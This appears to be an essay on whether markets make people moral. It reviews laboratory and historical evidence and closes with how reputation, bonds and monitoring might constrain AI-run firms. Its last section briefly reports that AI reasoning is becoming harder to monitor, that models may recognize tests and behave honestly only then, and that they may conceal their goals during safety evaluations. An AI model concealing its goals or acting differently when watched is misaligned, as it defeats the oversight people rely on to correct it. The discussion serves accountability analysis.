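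The experiment had four versions. In two, pairs bargained over how to split the 20 francs, for either one round or ten. In the other two, one student decided alone which splits to accept, again for one round or ten, while a passive partner received the rest. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, by each student's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each student's median price |
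|---|---|---|---|
| One student decides | 41.2 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Two students bargain | 41.8 | 74.5 | 56.6 |

Falk and Szech compared one round alone with ten rounds of bargaining. The same comparison here gives 41.2 and 74.5 percent, which is close to their result. But bargaining made almost no difference when the number of rounds was the same. Over ten rounds, the figure was 69.4 percent without bargaining and 74.5 percent with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The large differences were between one round and ten, whether or not people bargained.

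Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams used the lowest price each person accepted in any round, so more rounds gave people more chances to record a low price. A student who held out for 15 francs nine times and took 8 francs once counted the same as one who always took 8. Among the students who decided alone for ten rounds, 41 never changed their price, and 41.5 percent of them accepted 10 francs or less, the same share as in a single round. Of the 57 who did change their price, 89.5 percent accepted 10 francs or less when judged by their lowest price, but 42.1 percent did when judged by their highest.

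The median prices also show more selfishness over ten rounds than in one, so measurement does not explain the whole difference. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. The students did not become steadily more selfish over the rounds, so they were not gradually getting used to taking the money. Or people may have cared less about each choice because it had only a one-in-ten chance of counting.

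Bartling and colleagues conclude that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that market interaction erodes moral values. They do not rule out that markets sometimes do so, but they say less is known about this than people had thought.

A later experiment did find an effect of markets when repetition was held equal. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let students in Amsterdam earn money by cancelling donations of 1.50 euros for measles vaccine. Over four rounds, 59 percent of those deciding alone and 89 percent of those in a market cancelled at least one donation for 1.50 euros or less. In the first round, the figures were 49 and 62 percent, a difference that might be due to chance. The results may differ from those of the earlier study because these markets had ten traders instead of two, or because the people who decided alone had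 no passive partner who gained from their choice. Repetition therefore explains much of the mouse result, but perhaps not all of it.

### Buyers who pay to spare a stranger

In all these experiments, people could trade only by causing harm. But shoppers can often pay more for a harmless version. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a market that offered both versions. Bartling and Weber (2013) describe its rules in an earlier version of the paper.

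Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders who took no part in trading. Sellers could offer a harmful product or a harmless one, and either was worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful product cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while the harmless one cost the seller 10 points and hurt nobody. If both sold for 20, the buyer would earn 30 either way, but the seller would earn 20 from the harmful product and only 10 from the harmless one. A seller who chose the harmless product would therefore earn 10 points less unless the buyer paid more for it. Buyers could not tell which seller had offered what in earlier rounds, so sellers could not build a reputation. If everyone cared only about their own points, nobody would trade the harmless product.

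In Switzerland, about 45 percent of the products people bought were harmless, and this share stayed stable over 24 rounds. Buyers covered part of the extra cost of these products through higher prices, and sellers bore the rest. When more sellers competed, prices fell, but the share of harmless products rose slightly. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who saved money on the price could better afford to choose harmless products. Buyers bought only slightly fewer harmless products when they had to look up whether a product was harmful.

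Ziegler and colleagues still found that Swiss participants made the harmless choice about 14 percentage points less often in a market than outside one, though the difference is not statistically significant in every analysis.

Where people lived made a larger difference. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling said that harmless products made up about half the market in Switzerland but only 15 to 20 percent in China. Income may be part of the reason. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that buyers in the laboratory chose more responsible products when the researchers gave them more money. A richer society might therefore buy more harmless goods even if its people were no kinder.

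### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A buyer in the Swiss market who chose the harmless product knew that she had spared someone from harm. But in many markets, if one person refuses to do harm, someone else takes the business and the harm happens anyway. Economists call using this to justify doing harm the replacement excuse.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) assigned eight mice to each group of eight people. Each person chose privately between 10 euros and nothing, and if anyone took the money, all eight mice died. No group saved its mice, and more people took the money than when each person decided the fate of one mouse.

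The excuse was tempting because one person's refusal was unlikely to save the mice. If each of the other seven people has a 46 percent chance of taking the money, as in the original experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3 percent. Someone who gives up 10 euros therefore has about one chance in 75 of saving the mice. A person who judges acts by their results could conclude that refusing is nearly pointless, while someone who thinks killing is wrong in itself would refuse anyway.

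Falk and colleagues repeated the test with a choice between 10 euros and a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone gave about as often the second time as the first, but those in groups became more selfish. When people chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it. Nobody in these experiments bought or sold anything, so the excuse that one's own choice makes no difference is not unique to markets. Andrew Fastow, who hid Enron's losses as the energy company's finance chief, later said the company would "have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

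Competitive markets make the excuse widely available, however, because every trader has rivals who could make the trade instead. Ziegler and colleagues varied whether rivals could do so in their vaccine markets. Each of the ten traders could trade one unit in one version and three in another. In both, a trader who refused reduced total trade, since nobody else could use her share. The third version had no limit, so others could make every trade she turned down. The traders' joint gain shrank with each unit, until a buyer and a seller had only 20 cents to divide for cancelling a donation of 1.50 euros.

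| Limit for each trader | Trade as a share of what purely selfish people would do | Traders who tried to make the least profitable deals |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 78.3% | 32% |
| None | 99% | 83% |

Even among the half of traders who had put the higher value on the donations beforehand, 72 percent tried to make the 20-cent deals in the market without limits, so the trading there was not mostly the work of a few callous people. When Ziegler and colleagues filled markets only with people who had middling scruples, the traders still traded 99.8 percent of the selfish amount.

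The researchers also changed what traders expected of each other by showing them selected results from earlier sessions. Those who saw busy markets expected about seven of the other nine traders to be willing to trade a late, barely profitable unit, while those who saw quiet markets expected fewer than four. Among traders who had to move first, 70 percent of those shown busy markets tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of those shown quiet ones. Because the results were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the excuse itself changes behaviour.

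The traders in the unlimited market knew they were breaking a norm. Afterwards, participants from all three markets rated cancelling a donation about equally inappropriate, although they thought it slightly less bad in a market than when someone decided alone. The freedom to replace each other therefore greatly changed what people did while barely changing what they thought was right. According to a summary of an earlier version, written for a seminar at the University of Bologna, traders also came to believe that others were less moral than they really were. That belief strengthens the excuse for trading, because people who expect the worst of their rivals trade themselves, which gives those rivals reason to expect the worst of them.

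A strong enough norm may block the excuse. In their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people used the excuse where no social norm existed, but not where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. In the published version (2023), they wrote more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits use of the excuse. Mild disapproval is not enough, since most participants in the vaccine markets called the act inappropriate and did it anyway.

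The absence of the replacement excuse may also explain why adding sellers did not make behavior worse in the Swiss product market. Each buyer could buy only one product, and each purchase affected a particular bystander, so no other buyer could have harmed that bystander instead.

### Forty-five ways to ask one question

The mouse, leprosy and vaccine experiments differ in so many details that it is hard to know which details matter. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Competition and moral behavior* by asking many research teams to each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 people to a design and then to its competitive or non-competitive version.

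In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the fastest in the competitive version, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the first design, lying could help people win, so it measures how they behave under an incentive. In the second, people choose their gift after the contest, when it cannot affect who wins, so it is better evidence that competing changes people, even if only briefly.

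On average, competition worsened behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a typical competitor behaved worse than about 53 percent of the people who did not compete, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effect is statistically significant but very small. The estimate falls to 0.066, and the evidence for it is weaker, when the analysis accounts for four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other.

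Results varied between designs more than chance alone would explain. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition makes people behave worse, two gave such evidence that it makes them behave better, and the other 36 gave no such evidence either way. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. A researcher who ran one of these designs could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31.

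Most of this variation went unexplained. Results differed little by whether people could win by behaving badly, or by whether the design measured cheating, generosity or donations, although 45 designs are too few to detect modest differences. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly gave no clear evidence of an effect of competition.

This is the best single estimate of how competition affects behavior in the short run, because the teams could not hide unwelcome results. It is also a reason not to treat the mouse experiment, or the leprosy experiment done in response, as settling how markets affect behavior. But many of the 45 designs were contests with no buyer, seller or price, and all took place online between strangers, so they are better evidence about rivalry than about trade.

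### Typing Adam Smith in Tagalog

Chen and Reinhart found that competition affected workers differently in rich and poor countries, but they had much less data. In May 2009 they hired 180 people online, mostly Americans and Indians, to type out passages from a translation of *The Wealth of Nations* into Tagalog, which was not their native language. After three paragraphs, half the workers continued at 10 cents a paragraph. The others competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate typist earned 30 cents a paragraph and the other two earned nothing.

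Each worker then answered a version of the trolley problem. In one version, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Chen and Reinhart count those who refuse to push him as committed to moral rules. Among the competing workers, 13 percent thought it permissible to push him, compared with 47 percent of those on fixed pay, but fewer than 50 workers in each group saw this version. In a separate group that typed one paragraph, about 23 percent thought it permissible, so most of the gap arose because the workers on fixed pay were unusually likely to approve of pushing him.

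Chen and Reinhart report that the effect reverses as national income rises, but their simplest estimates imply that it only shrinks. Across both versions of the puzzle, competing workers were about 16 percentage points less willing to sacrifice one person for five at the average income in the sample, and only about 4 points less willing at the income of the United States. Chen and Reinhart advise caution, because other differences between rich and poor countries could produce the same pattern.

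The workers could also give 10 cents to the Red Cross or Red Crescent. Of those who competed, 54 percent of the winners and 32 percent of the losers gave, although none yet knew who had won. The task took about half an hour, and Chen and Reinhart do not know whether any effect lasted. Refusing to push a man off a bridge also shows little about whether someone would overcharge a customer.

### When a price replaces an obligation

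Markets also put prices on things that people used to do out of duty or kindness, and this may change behaviour even when nobody competes. A famous example comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to stay late because some parents did not pick up their children on time. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report that lateness rose after six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

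Gneezy and Rustichini's title, "A Fine Is a Price", gives one explanation. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher and might feel guilty. Afterwards, the parent could think of the extra time as a service with a low price. The guilt did not return when the fine ended. The fine was small, though, and a much larger one might well have made parents punctual, though no more considerate.

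Payment can displace moral motives, but it does not always do so. In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered people a small payment to take the health check that new blood donors need. The share of women who agreed fell by almost half, while the share of men did not change significantly. The fall disappeared when people could give the money to a children's charity, which suggests that some women had not wanted to look as if they were doing it for the money. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of rewards for actual blood donations and found that 18 of the 19 rewards increased donations.

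The risk therefore seems greatest where the payment is small and people had been acting out of an unspoken obligation or to show that they were generous. Bartling and Weber call such evidence indirect because it does not come from observing people trading with one another. It is more useful for deciding whether to put a price on a favour than for judging whether merchants become less honest.

### Ninety minutes and several generations

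These experiments seem to contradict the field studies, in which people with more exposure to markets were fairer or more honest, but much of the disagreement arises because the two make different comparisons. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, and the students in Bonn, Zurich and Amsterdam who decided alone had grown up with markets just as much as those who traded. If growing up in a market society teaches people to be fair to strangers, both groups had learned it long before they arrived. The experiments can show how a particular market affects people who already have those norms, but not where the norms came from.

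The two kinds of study also measure the treatment of different people. In Ethiopia, people near livestock markets cooperated more with members of their own group, which Rustagi explains by arguing that trade in animals suffers unless people learn not to cheat. But no trade suffers when a mouse dies or a child in another country misses a vaccination. If norms of honesty develop because traders need them, there is little reason to expect them to protect outsiders whom nobody trades with. Markets could therefore make the same person more cooperative within their group and more willing to harm outsiders.

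The Greenland result is harder to fit into this account. People there who made their living through the market were honest even when a lie would have taken money from a stranger they would never trade with. But each of them rolled a die alone, so anyone who passed up money could not think that somebody else would take it instead. In the vaccine markets, participants could think that somebody else would act if they didn't, and people who still called the act wrong went ahead with it.

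## Why did commerce coexist with slavery and conquest?

In the vaccine markets, traders harmed children who had no part in the deal. European merchants did far worse in the eighteenth century, while writers were praising commerce as gentle. Slave ships took about 12.5 million Africans on board for the Atlantic crossing between 1501 and 1866, about half of them in the eighteenth century. Meanwhile, European trading companies with their own armies fought for territory in Asia.

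Slave traders needed the virtues that Ricard's handbook praises. The historians Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson describe how British captains at Old Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, advanced goods on credit to African dealers. The dealers left relatives with the captains as pledges until they delivered the promised captives. A captain who sailed off with the pledges would have found it hard to trade there again. So both sides had good reason to keep their promises to deliver captives and return pledges.

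Some contemporaries who praised commerce also condemned slavery. Terjanian quotes a poem in praise of commerce, honoured by the French Academy in 1754, in which the poet stops midway to call the slave trade an "odious" commerce. The *Histoire des deux Indes* (1770), a bestselling history of European colonies to which Diderot contributed, predicted that trade would bring universal peace, but also attacked slavery, piracy and monopoly. A century later, Marx described how Dutch colonial officials stole people on Celebes to get slaves for Java, and added sarcastically that this was doux commerce.

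### Montesquieu, Smith and Condorcet on slavery and the companies

Montesquieu discussed slavery in Book XV of *The Spirit of the Laws*, five books before his praise of commerce. He thought it harmed the master as well as the slave, because the master grows used to being harsh, angry and cruel. One chapter lists slave owners' excuses, including that sugar would otherwise cost too much, and most readers take it as satire. But he also wrote that slavery offends reason less in hot countries, where he believed people would do heavy work only from fear of punishment, though he then doubted whether any climate required it. His chapter on gentle morals does not mention slavery. In Book XXI he wrote that some nations were wise to let merchant companies rule distant lands purely for trade, since this added to the nation's power without burdening the state at home.

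Smith was harsher, describing enslaved Africans in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* as "nations of heroes" and their masters as "the refuse of the jails of Europe". In *The Wealth of Nations* he argued that slaves cost more than free workers in the end. Planters used them anyway because "the pride of man makes him love to domineer", and because sugar was profitable enough to cover the extra cost. On this account, the profits of trade paid for cruelty instead of discouraging it. He went further in his Glasgow lectures, saying that a society's wealth and freedom make its slaves more miserable. In a poor country a master works and eats beside his few slaves, but a rich master has many slaves, hardly knows them and fears them.

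Smith also explained why trade with distant peoples had gone so badly for them. When Europeans reached America and the East Indies, they were so much stronger that they could "commit with impunity every sort of injustice". He thought nations would respect one another's rights only if they were equally strong and therefore feared each other. He hoped trade would eventually equalize their strength by spreading knowledge.

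Condorcet attacked slavery under a false name in 1781. He called it a crime worse than theft to enslave people or to buy, sell or keep slaves, and concluded that the state owed slave owners no more compensation than it owes a thief who has to return stolen goods. But he proposed freeing the slaves gradually, over several decades. In the same book where he praised the spirit of commerce, he condemned Europe's trading monopolies, its treachery and its murderous contempt for people of another colour or faith. He expected free trade to end the monopolies.

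### The East India Company in Bengal

In the first half of the eighteenth century, the English East India Company had to bargain in Bengal. It paid for cotton and silk cloth largely with silver from Europe. It needed the goodwill of the nawab, who ruled the province. Weavers who disliked its terms could often sell to Dutch, French or Asian merchants instead.

In 1757 the East India Company's army defeated the nawab of Bengal at Plassey and replaced him with a more cooperative ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the company had also defeated, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company could now use that tax revenue to buy Bengal's cloth, and use force against people who refused its prices.

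The East India Company's agents were already coercing people in Bengal before the company was granted the right to collect taxes there. In 1762 the nawab, Mir Qasim, complained to the company's governor that they seized goods for a quarter of their value and made villagers pay five rupees for things worth one. William Bolts, a former employee, wrote in 1772 that agents forced weavers into contracts at 15 to 40 percent below the market price and had them flogged if they sold to anyone else. Both men had quarrelled with the company, but they agree that its agents forced people to trade at unfair prices. Warren Hastings, a later governor, reported that a famine in 1769 and 1770 had killed at least a third of Bengal's people, though some historians think that figure too high. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than before the famine, and admitted that it had used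 force to do so.

The company treated people in London differently. It paid interest on its bonds, sold its goods at public auctions and raised its dividend to 12.5 percent in 1771. Lenders could refuse to renew their loans, shareholders could sell, and merchants could stay away from the auctions. When the company ran short of money in 1772, it had to ask the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, limited its dividends and put its rule in India under closer supervision. The company was not always honest in London either, since its employees in Bengal enriched themselves at its expense. But unlike weavers in Bengal, its creditors could make it negotiate.

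Smith blamed the East India Company's system more than its employees. He wrote that an employee wanted to leave India with his fortune as soon as possible and, once he had left, would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. A trader who is about to retire has less reason to protect his reputation, and the company's army made this problem worse.

The case of Bengal suggests that commerce restrains people's conduct only towards those whose cooperation they need and cannot force, a condition that the doux commerce thesis usually leaves out. In a passage that Hirschman quotes, Ricard's handbook says that commerce attaches people to one another through "mutual utility". But the company needed weavers, and planters needed field hands, as much as any merchant needs his suppliers. Being useful did not protect these workers, because the company and the planters could take their work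 without their consent. People whom nobody needs have even less protection, which is why it matters whether AI-run firms would need people at all.

### What the slave trade did to trust in Africa

Trade under these conditions can make people less trusting as well as fail to civilize them. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) found that the slave trade had this effect and that it lasted for generations.

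Early in the slave trade, most captives came from wars and raids. Later, people increasingly seized or tricked those close to them, partly because they could exchange captives for guns and iron weapons to protect themselves. In the 1840s a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40 percent said they had been kidnapped, and almost 20 percent said relatives or friends had sold them. Mistrust was sensible under such conditions, and parents may have taught it to their children.

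Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many slaves the Atlantic and Indian Ocean trades had taken from each ethnic group, using records of about 100,000 slaves of known origin. They matched these estimates to a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries, and compared people in the same country with similar education, work and living conditions. If a group's slave exports relative to its land area were one standard deviation higher, its members' trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The effect was largest for trust in neighbours, but it also appeared in trust in relatives.

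These differences are real but modest. Slave exports account for only about 1 percent of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

Groups that were already suspicious of each other might have sold more slaves, so the link between slave exports and mistrust does not by itself show that the trade caused the mistrust. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast. Buyers waited at the ports, so groups near the sea lost more people. Most of the region had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so distance from the sea should not have affected trust in other ways. When they used only the differences in slave exports that distance predicts, the effect on trust was about as large as before, or larger. They also found that in places without this history, namely ten Asian countries and a sample from Chile and northern Europe, people near the coast were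 no less trusting than people inland. Some doubt remains because coastal Africans also had more contact with Europeans outside the slave trade. Nunn and Wantchekon allowed for missions, railways and explorers' routes, but these are rough measures of colonial rule.

They then asked whether people had inherited mistrust or were reacting to bad courts and officials around them. About 45 percent of the people in the survey lived outside their ancestors' homeland. Among them, what had happened to their ethnic group affected trust at least twice as much as what had happened where they now lived. Trade appears to have changed people's internalized norms, but for the worse.

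### Indian ports where neighbours needed each other

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) studied a happier case, the medieval ports of India. Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth, mainly because only they could enter the world's largest textile market, which was held during the pilgrimage to Mecca. Jha asked why local Hindus did not rob these wealthy newcomers, as majorities have robbed trading minorities in many other countries.

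He starts with what an attacker gains. If a Hindu weaver attacks a Muslim weaver, he gets the loot and may also drive away a competitor. If he attacks a Muslim shipper, he gets the loot once, but other shippers may leave for a safer port, and everyone in town then pays more for foreign goods. The threat of losing trade protects the shippers only if nobody can take over their business. A mob cannot seize a network of contacts in Arabia the way it can seize a warehouse or learn a craft. The locals also need a share of the profits, or they may be tempted to take everything in a hungry year. Competition helped give them that share, because any Muslim could join the trade by following the pilgrims' route, which kept prices down.

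Jha then counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on the trade.

| Towns | Number of towns | Share with any riot | Average number of riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Towns with a natural harbour that did not become medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

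After allowing for geography, Jha estimates that medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone to riots. They were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, two traits that people usually associate with more violence.

The second row of the table is a reason for some caution, because towns with natural harbours seldom had riots even if they had never been medieval ports. Part of the contrast between medieval ports and other towns may therefore come from being on the coast. When Jha used natural harbours to isolate the effect of medieval trade, the estimates pointed the same way but were often too imprecise to be conclusive.

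His other comparisons are more persuasive because they separate this kind of trade from trade in general. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy what Muslim merchants did, were if anything more prone to riots. Ports of the colonial period were no more peaceful than other towns. But 13 medieval ports remained peaceful after their harbours silted up, so continuing trade cannot explain the peace there.

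Medieval trade may have had lasting effects on relations between Hindus and Muslims, as a comparison of Surat and Ahmadabad suggests. The cities are less than 140 miles apart and have similar shares of Muslims. In Surat, a medieval port, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, specialized in goods such as hardware that many Hindus avoided selling, and paid for clinics that also served non-Muslims. Ahmadabad was a royal capital, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons and lived in separate walled quarters. Riots there in 2002 lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people. Surat also had violence that year, but less. Mutual dependence seems to have begun as self-interest and then shaped customs, charities and choices of work that lasted longer than the original trade.

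*Heterogeneity and Exchange* makes a similar argument about medieval Spain, where Christians, Jews and Muslims lived together in relative peace. Foreign merchants there could buy safe-conducts, or promises of protection, and the paper credits the resulting trade with reducing conflict. But merchants buy protection only where somebody might otherwise harm them, and it is worth buying only if the seller can restrain others. So in Spain, too, some control over force had to come before the trade.

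### Does trade prevent war?

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) finds that trade between two nations favours peace, as Montesquieu argued, but that those nations' trade with other countries can make war between them more likely.

In their model, a dispute turns into war when negotiations fail. Each government knows its own prospects in a war better than its opponent does, and may exaggerate them to win concessions. The more both sides would lose by fighting, the less likely they are to let the talks collapse. A country that buys all its coal from a neighbour would lose its supply in a war, so it has good reason to compromise. If it can also buy coal from ten other countries, it would lose less by fighting the neighbour and can be more stubborn in negotiations.

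Martin and colleagues tested this on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Pairs of countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, but pairs that were more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to. Both kinds of trade grew over the last thirty years of that period, and the researchers estimate that the net effect raised the risk of conflict by around 20 percent between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart and changed it very little between distant ones.

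Ukraine, for example, traded less with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig estimate in *Can sanctions deter wars?* (2026) that this drop in trade reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war but also made one more likely. Their model was fitted to data on the war that followed, so the estimate illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

Dependence also has to be mutual. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* recalls Hirschman's 1945 argument, made long before he wrote about doux commerce, that when one country needs the trade much more than its partner does, the partner can threaten to cut it off. A small country that sells nearly everything to one large buyer may stay at peace with that buyer, but only by giving in to its demands.

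### Was slavery commerce at all?

Defenders of the thesis reply that slavery was coercion, and that commerce means exchange between people who are free to refuse. Condorcet's comparison with theft implies this. The reply is right as a moral judgement, since the captives never consented and a planter could keep them only with the backing of the law and armed men. The East India Company also committed its worst abuses after it had become a government.

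But this reply weakens the thesis considerably. If only unforced exchange counts as commerce, then something else has to remove the force before commerce can soften conduct. That could be a court, a ruler or, as Smith thought, equal strength on both sides. The thesis would then explain little about how a violent society becomes peaceful, though this is what Montesquieu meant when he wrote that commerce softens barbarous morals.

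The reply also does not explain the slave traders' characters. A Liverpool merchant who invested in slave voyages borrowed, insured and settled his accounts with people who were free to refuse him. These dealings were commerce by any definition. If he learned honesty and consideration from them, he did not show either to the people in the hold. Defenders also cannot define commerce narrowly when counting its harms and broadly when counting its benefits. An English family in 1780 would have scored high on the measure of market integration that Henrich's team used, partly because it bought slave-grown sugar.

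A better defence is that commerce helped to end slavery. The historian Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that long-distance trade taught people to keep promises over years and to think about the distant effects of their actions, which led some to feel responsible for suffering they had never seen. The timing fits Britain, a leading commercial nation, where by one campaigner's estimate about 300,000 people gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s. It does not fit the Dutch, Smith's example of an honest commercial people, who produced no comparable movement and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863.

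## Which of these mechanisms would work in a firm run by AI?

People ran the businesses of the eighteenth century, but in May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents or robots. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), such a "non-human corporation" could sign contracts and own assets without any human shareholders. Even its most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

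In June, the minister Federico Sturzenegger told the Senate that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). In September, when the plan was still a bill, experts warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity" in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Who is right depends partly on whether human firms are honest because of their incentives, which software can face too, or because of the people in them.

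| Mechanism | What it requires | Would an AI-run firm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A lasting name, future trade to lose and a fair chance of discovery | Yes, if a new name is expensive |
| Selection | Firms that differ in honesty, and cheats that fail | Yes, and perhaps faster, but it can also favour cheats |
| Habit | Experience that changes the trader | Only if someone retrains the model on its trading |
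| Internalized norm | A rule that holds when nobody is watching | Possibly, from training, but the firm can switch to another model |
| Social ties | People who can befriend, refuse or report each other | Mostly not |
| Mutual dependence | Two sides that need each other and cannot take what they need by force | Only while the firm needs people |

### Names, copies and assets

Reputation restrains a seller only if he will still be the same seller next year. This is easy to check for a baker but hard for an AI system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and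 nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

The story is fiction, but companies already build systems this way. Srinivasan (2026) describes how one agent divides a request and passes the parts to specialized agents, often from different companies. Emerging liability rules are designed for cases with a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification traces each act to a human who may be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out a lasting AI agent with stable goals, so that penalties fall on the agent that did the harm. Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarizes, argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to its developers or users without treating the system as a person. Arbel and colleagues reply that punishing people isn't enough when AI agents make countless decisions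 that nobody reviews.

One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would need a digital certificate to make a contract or spend money, so every valid contract or payment could be traced to the company and its owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that any change of owner would be publicly recorded. The company would also own the computing power that its AI managers run on. If it had to pay damages, the managers would have fewer resources to pursue their goals, whatever those goals were.

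This would make it harder for a human owner caught cheating to start again under a new name, though he could pay someone else to pose as the owner. It would do less to constrain the AI, because closing a company does not delete the model that ran it, and the same model may be running a thousand other firms.

The threat of bankruptcy would make an AI more careful to obey the law only if the model making the decisions aims to keep that particular company alive. A model instructed to maximize this quarter's profit may have no such aim. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, overlooks this problem in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), his reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. Milei points out that Harari also compares bankruptcy to death for an AI. If so, Milei says, an AI has more to lose than a human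 executive and should be more careful to obey the law. He argues more convincingly that a victim who can claim against a company's assets is better off than one who can claim against nothing. The company then needs enough assets to cover the harm it might do, or victims who win in court will collect little.

Copying can also make reputation a stronger deterrent to cheating. Suppose each act of cheating has a 1 percent chance of being discovered. A shopkeeper who cheats ten times will probably never be caught. If copies of a model cheat once in each of a thousand shops, at least one will almost certainly be caught, and the model's developer could lose a lot if customers then avoid every shop that uses it. This only works if customers know which model a shop uses and can judge whether the model or the shop's instructions were at fault.

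### Bonds, records and tests

A bond is money that a firm deposits and loses if it is caught cheating, and a large enough bond can make up for a low chance of discovery. If cheating on a deal gains $40 and half of all cheats are caught, a bond of $80 removes the expected gain. If only one in twenty is caught, the bond has to be $800. A firm whose software makes 10,000 deals at once could cheat on all of them before anyone complained, so it would need a bond for each.

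Misconduct could be easier to detect in AI systems than in people. AI systems can log everything they do, and many write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor, often another AI system, can check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "monitorability" to mean how well outsiders can tell what a system is doing.

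That advantage is shrinking. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One sign is that models can work out more without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

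Pachocki and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning. Other parts of training can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. They call measures of both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable.

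Being unable to read an AI's reasoning matters more to owners and courts than to customers. Customers could never read a human merchant's thoughts either. They can still weigh the sugar they buy, and their own software could check every delivery for the small shortages that kept the London grocer Francis Newton in business. But an owner wants to stop a fraud before the customer finds it, and a court may need to know whether a false invoice was a mistake. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter 2026) argues for this reason that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

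Developers can also test a model before it handles any money. A shopkeeper who is overpaid twice may suspect an experiment, but a model can face the same sale ten thousand times, with different sums and no memory of earlier attempts. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats such audits as one part of oversight, along with monitoring in use and investigation after an incident. However, a model may recognize a test and behave honestly only while it lasts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites research by Greenblatt and colleagues showing that models may conceal their goals during safety evaluations.

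Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems a legal duty to log what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitors and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Regulators cannot get a comparable copy of a human manager's brain. If firms run by AI turn out to be more honest than those run by people, powers like these are a likely reason.

### Faster selection

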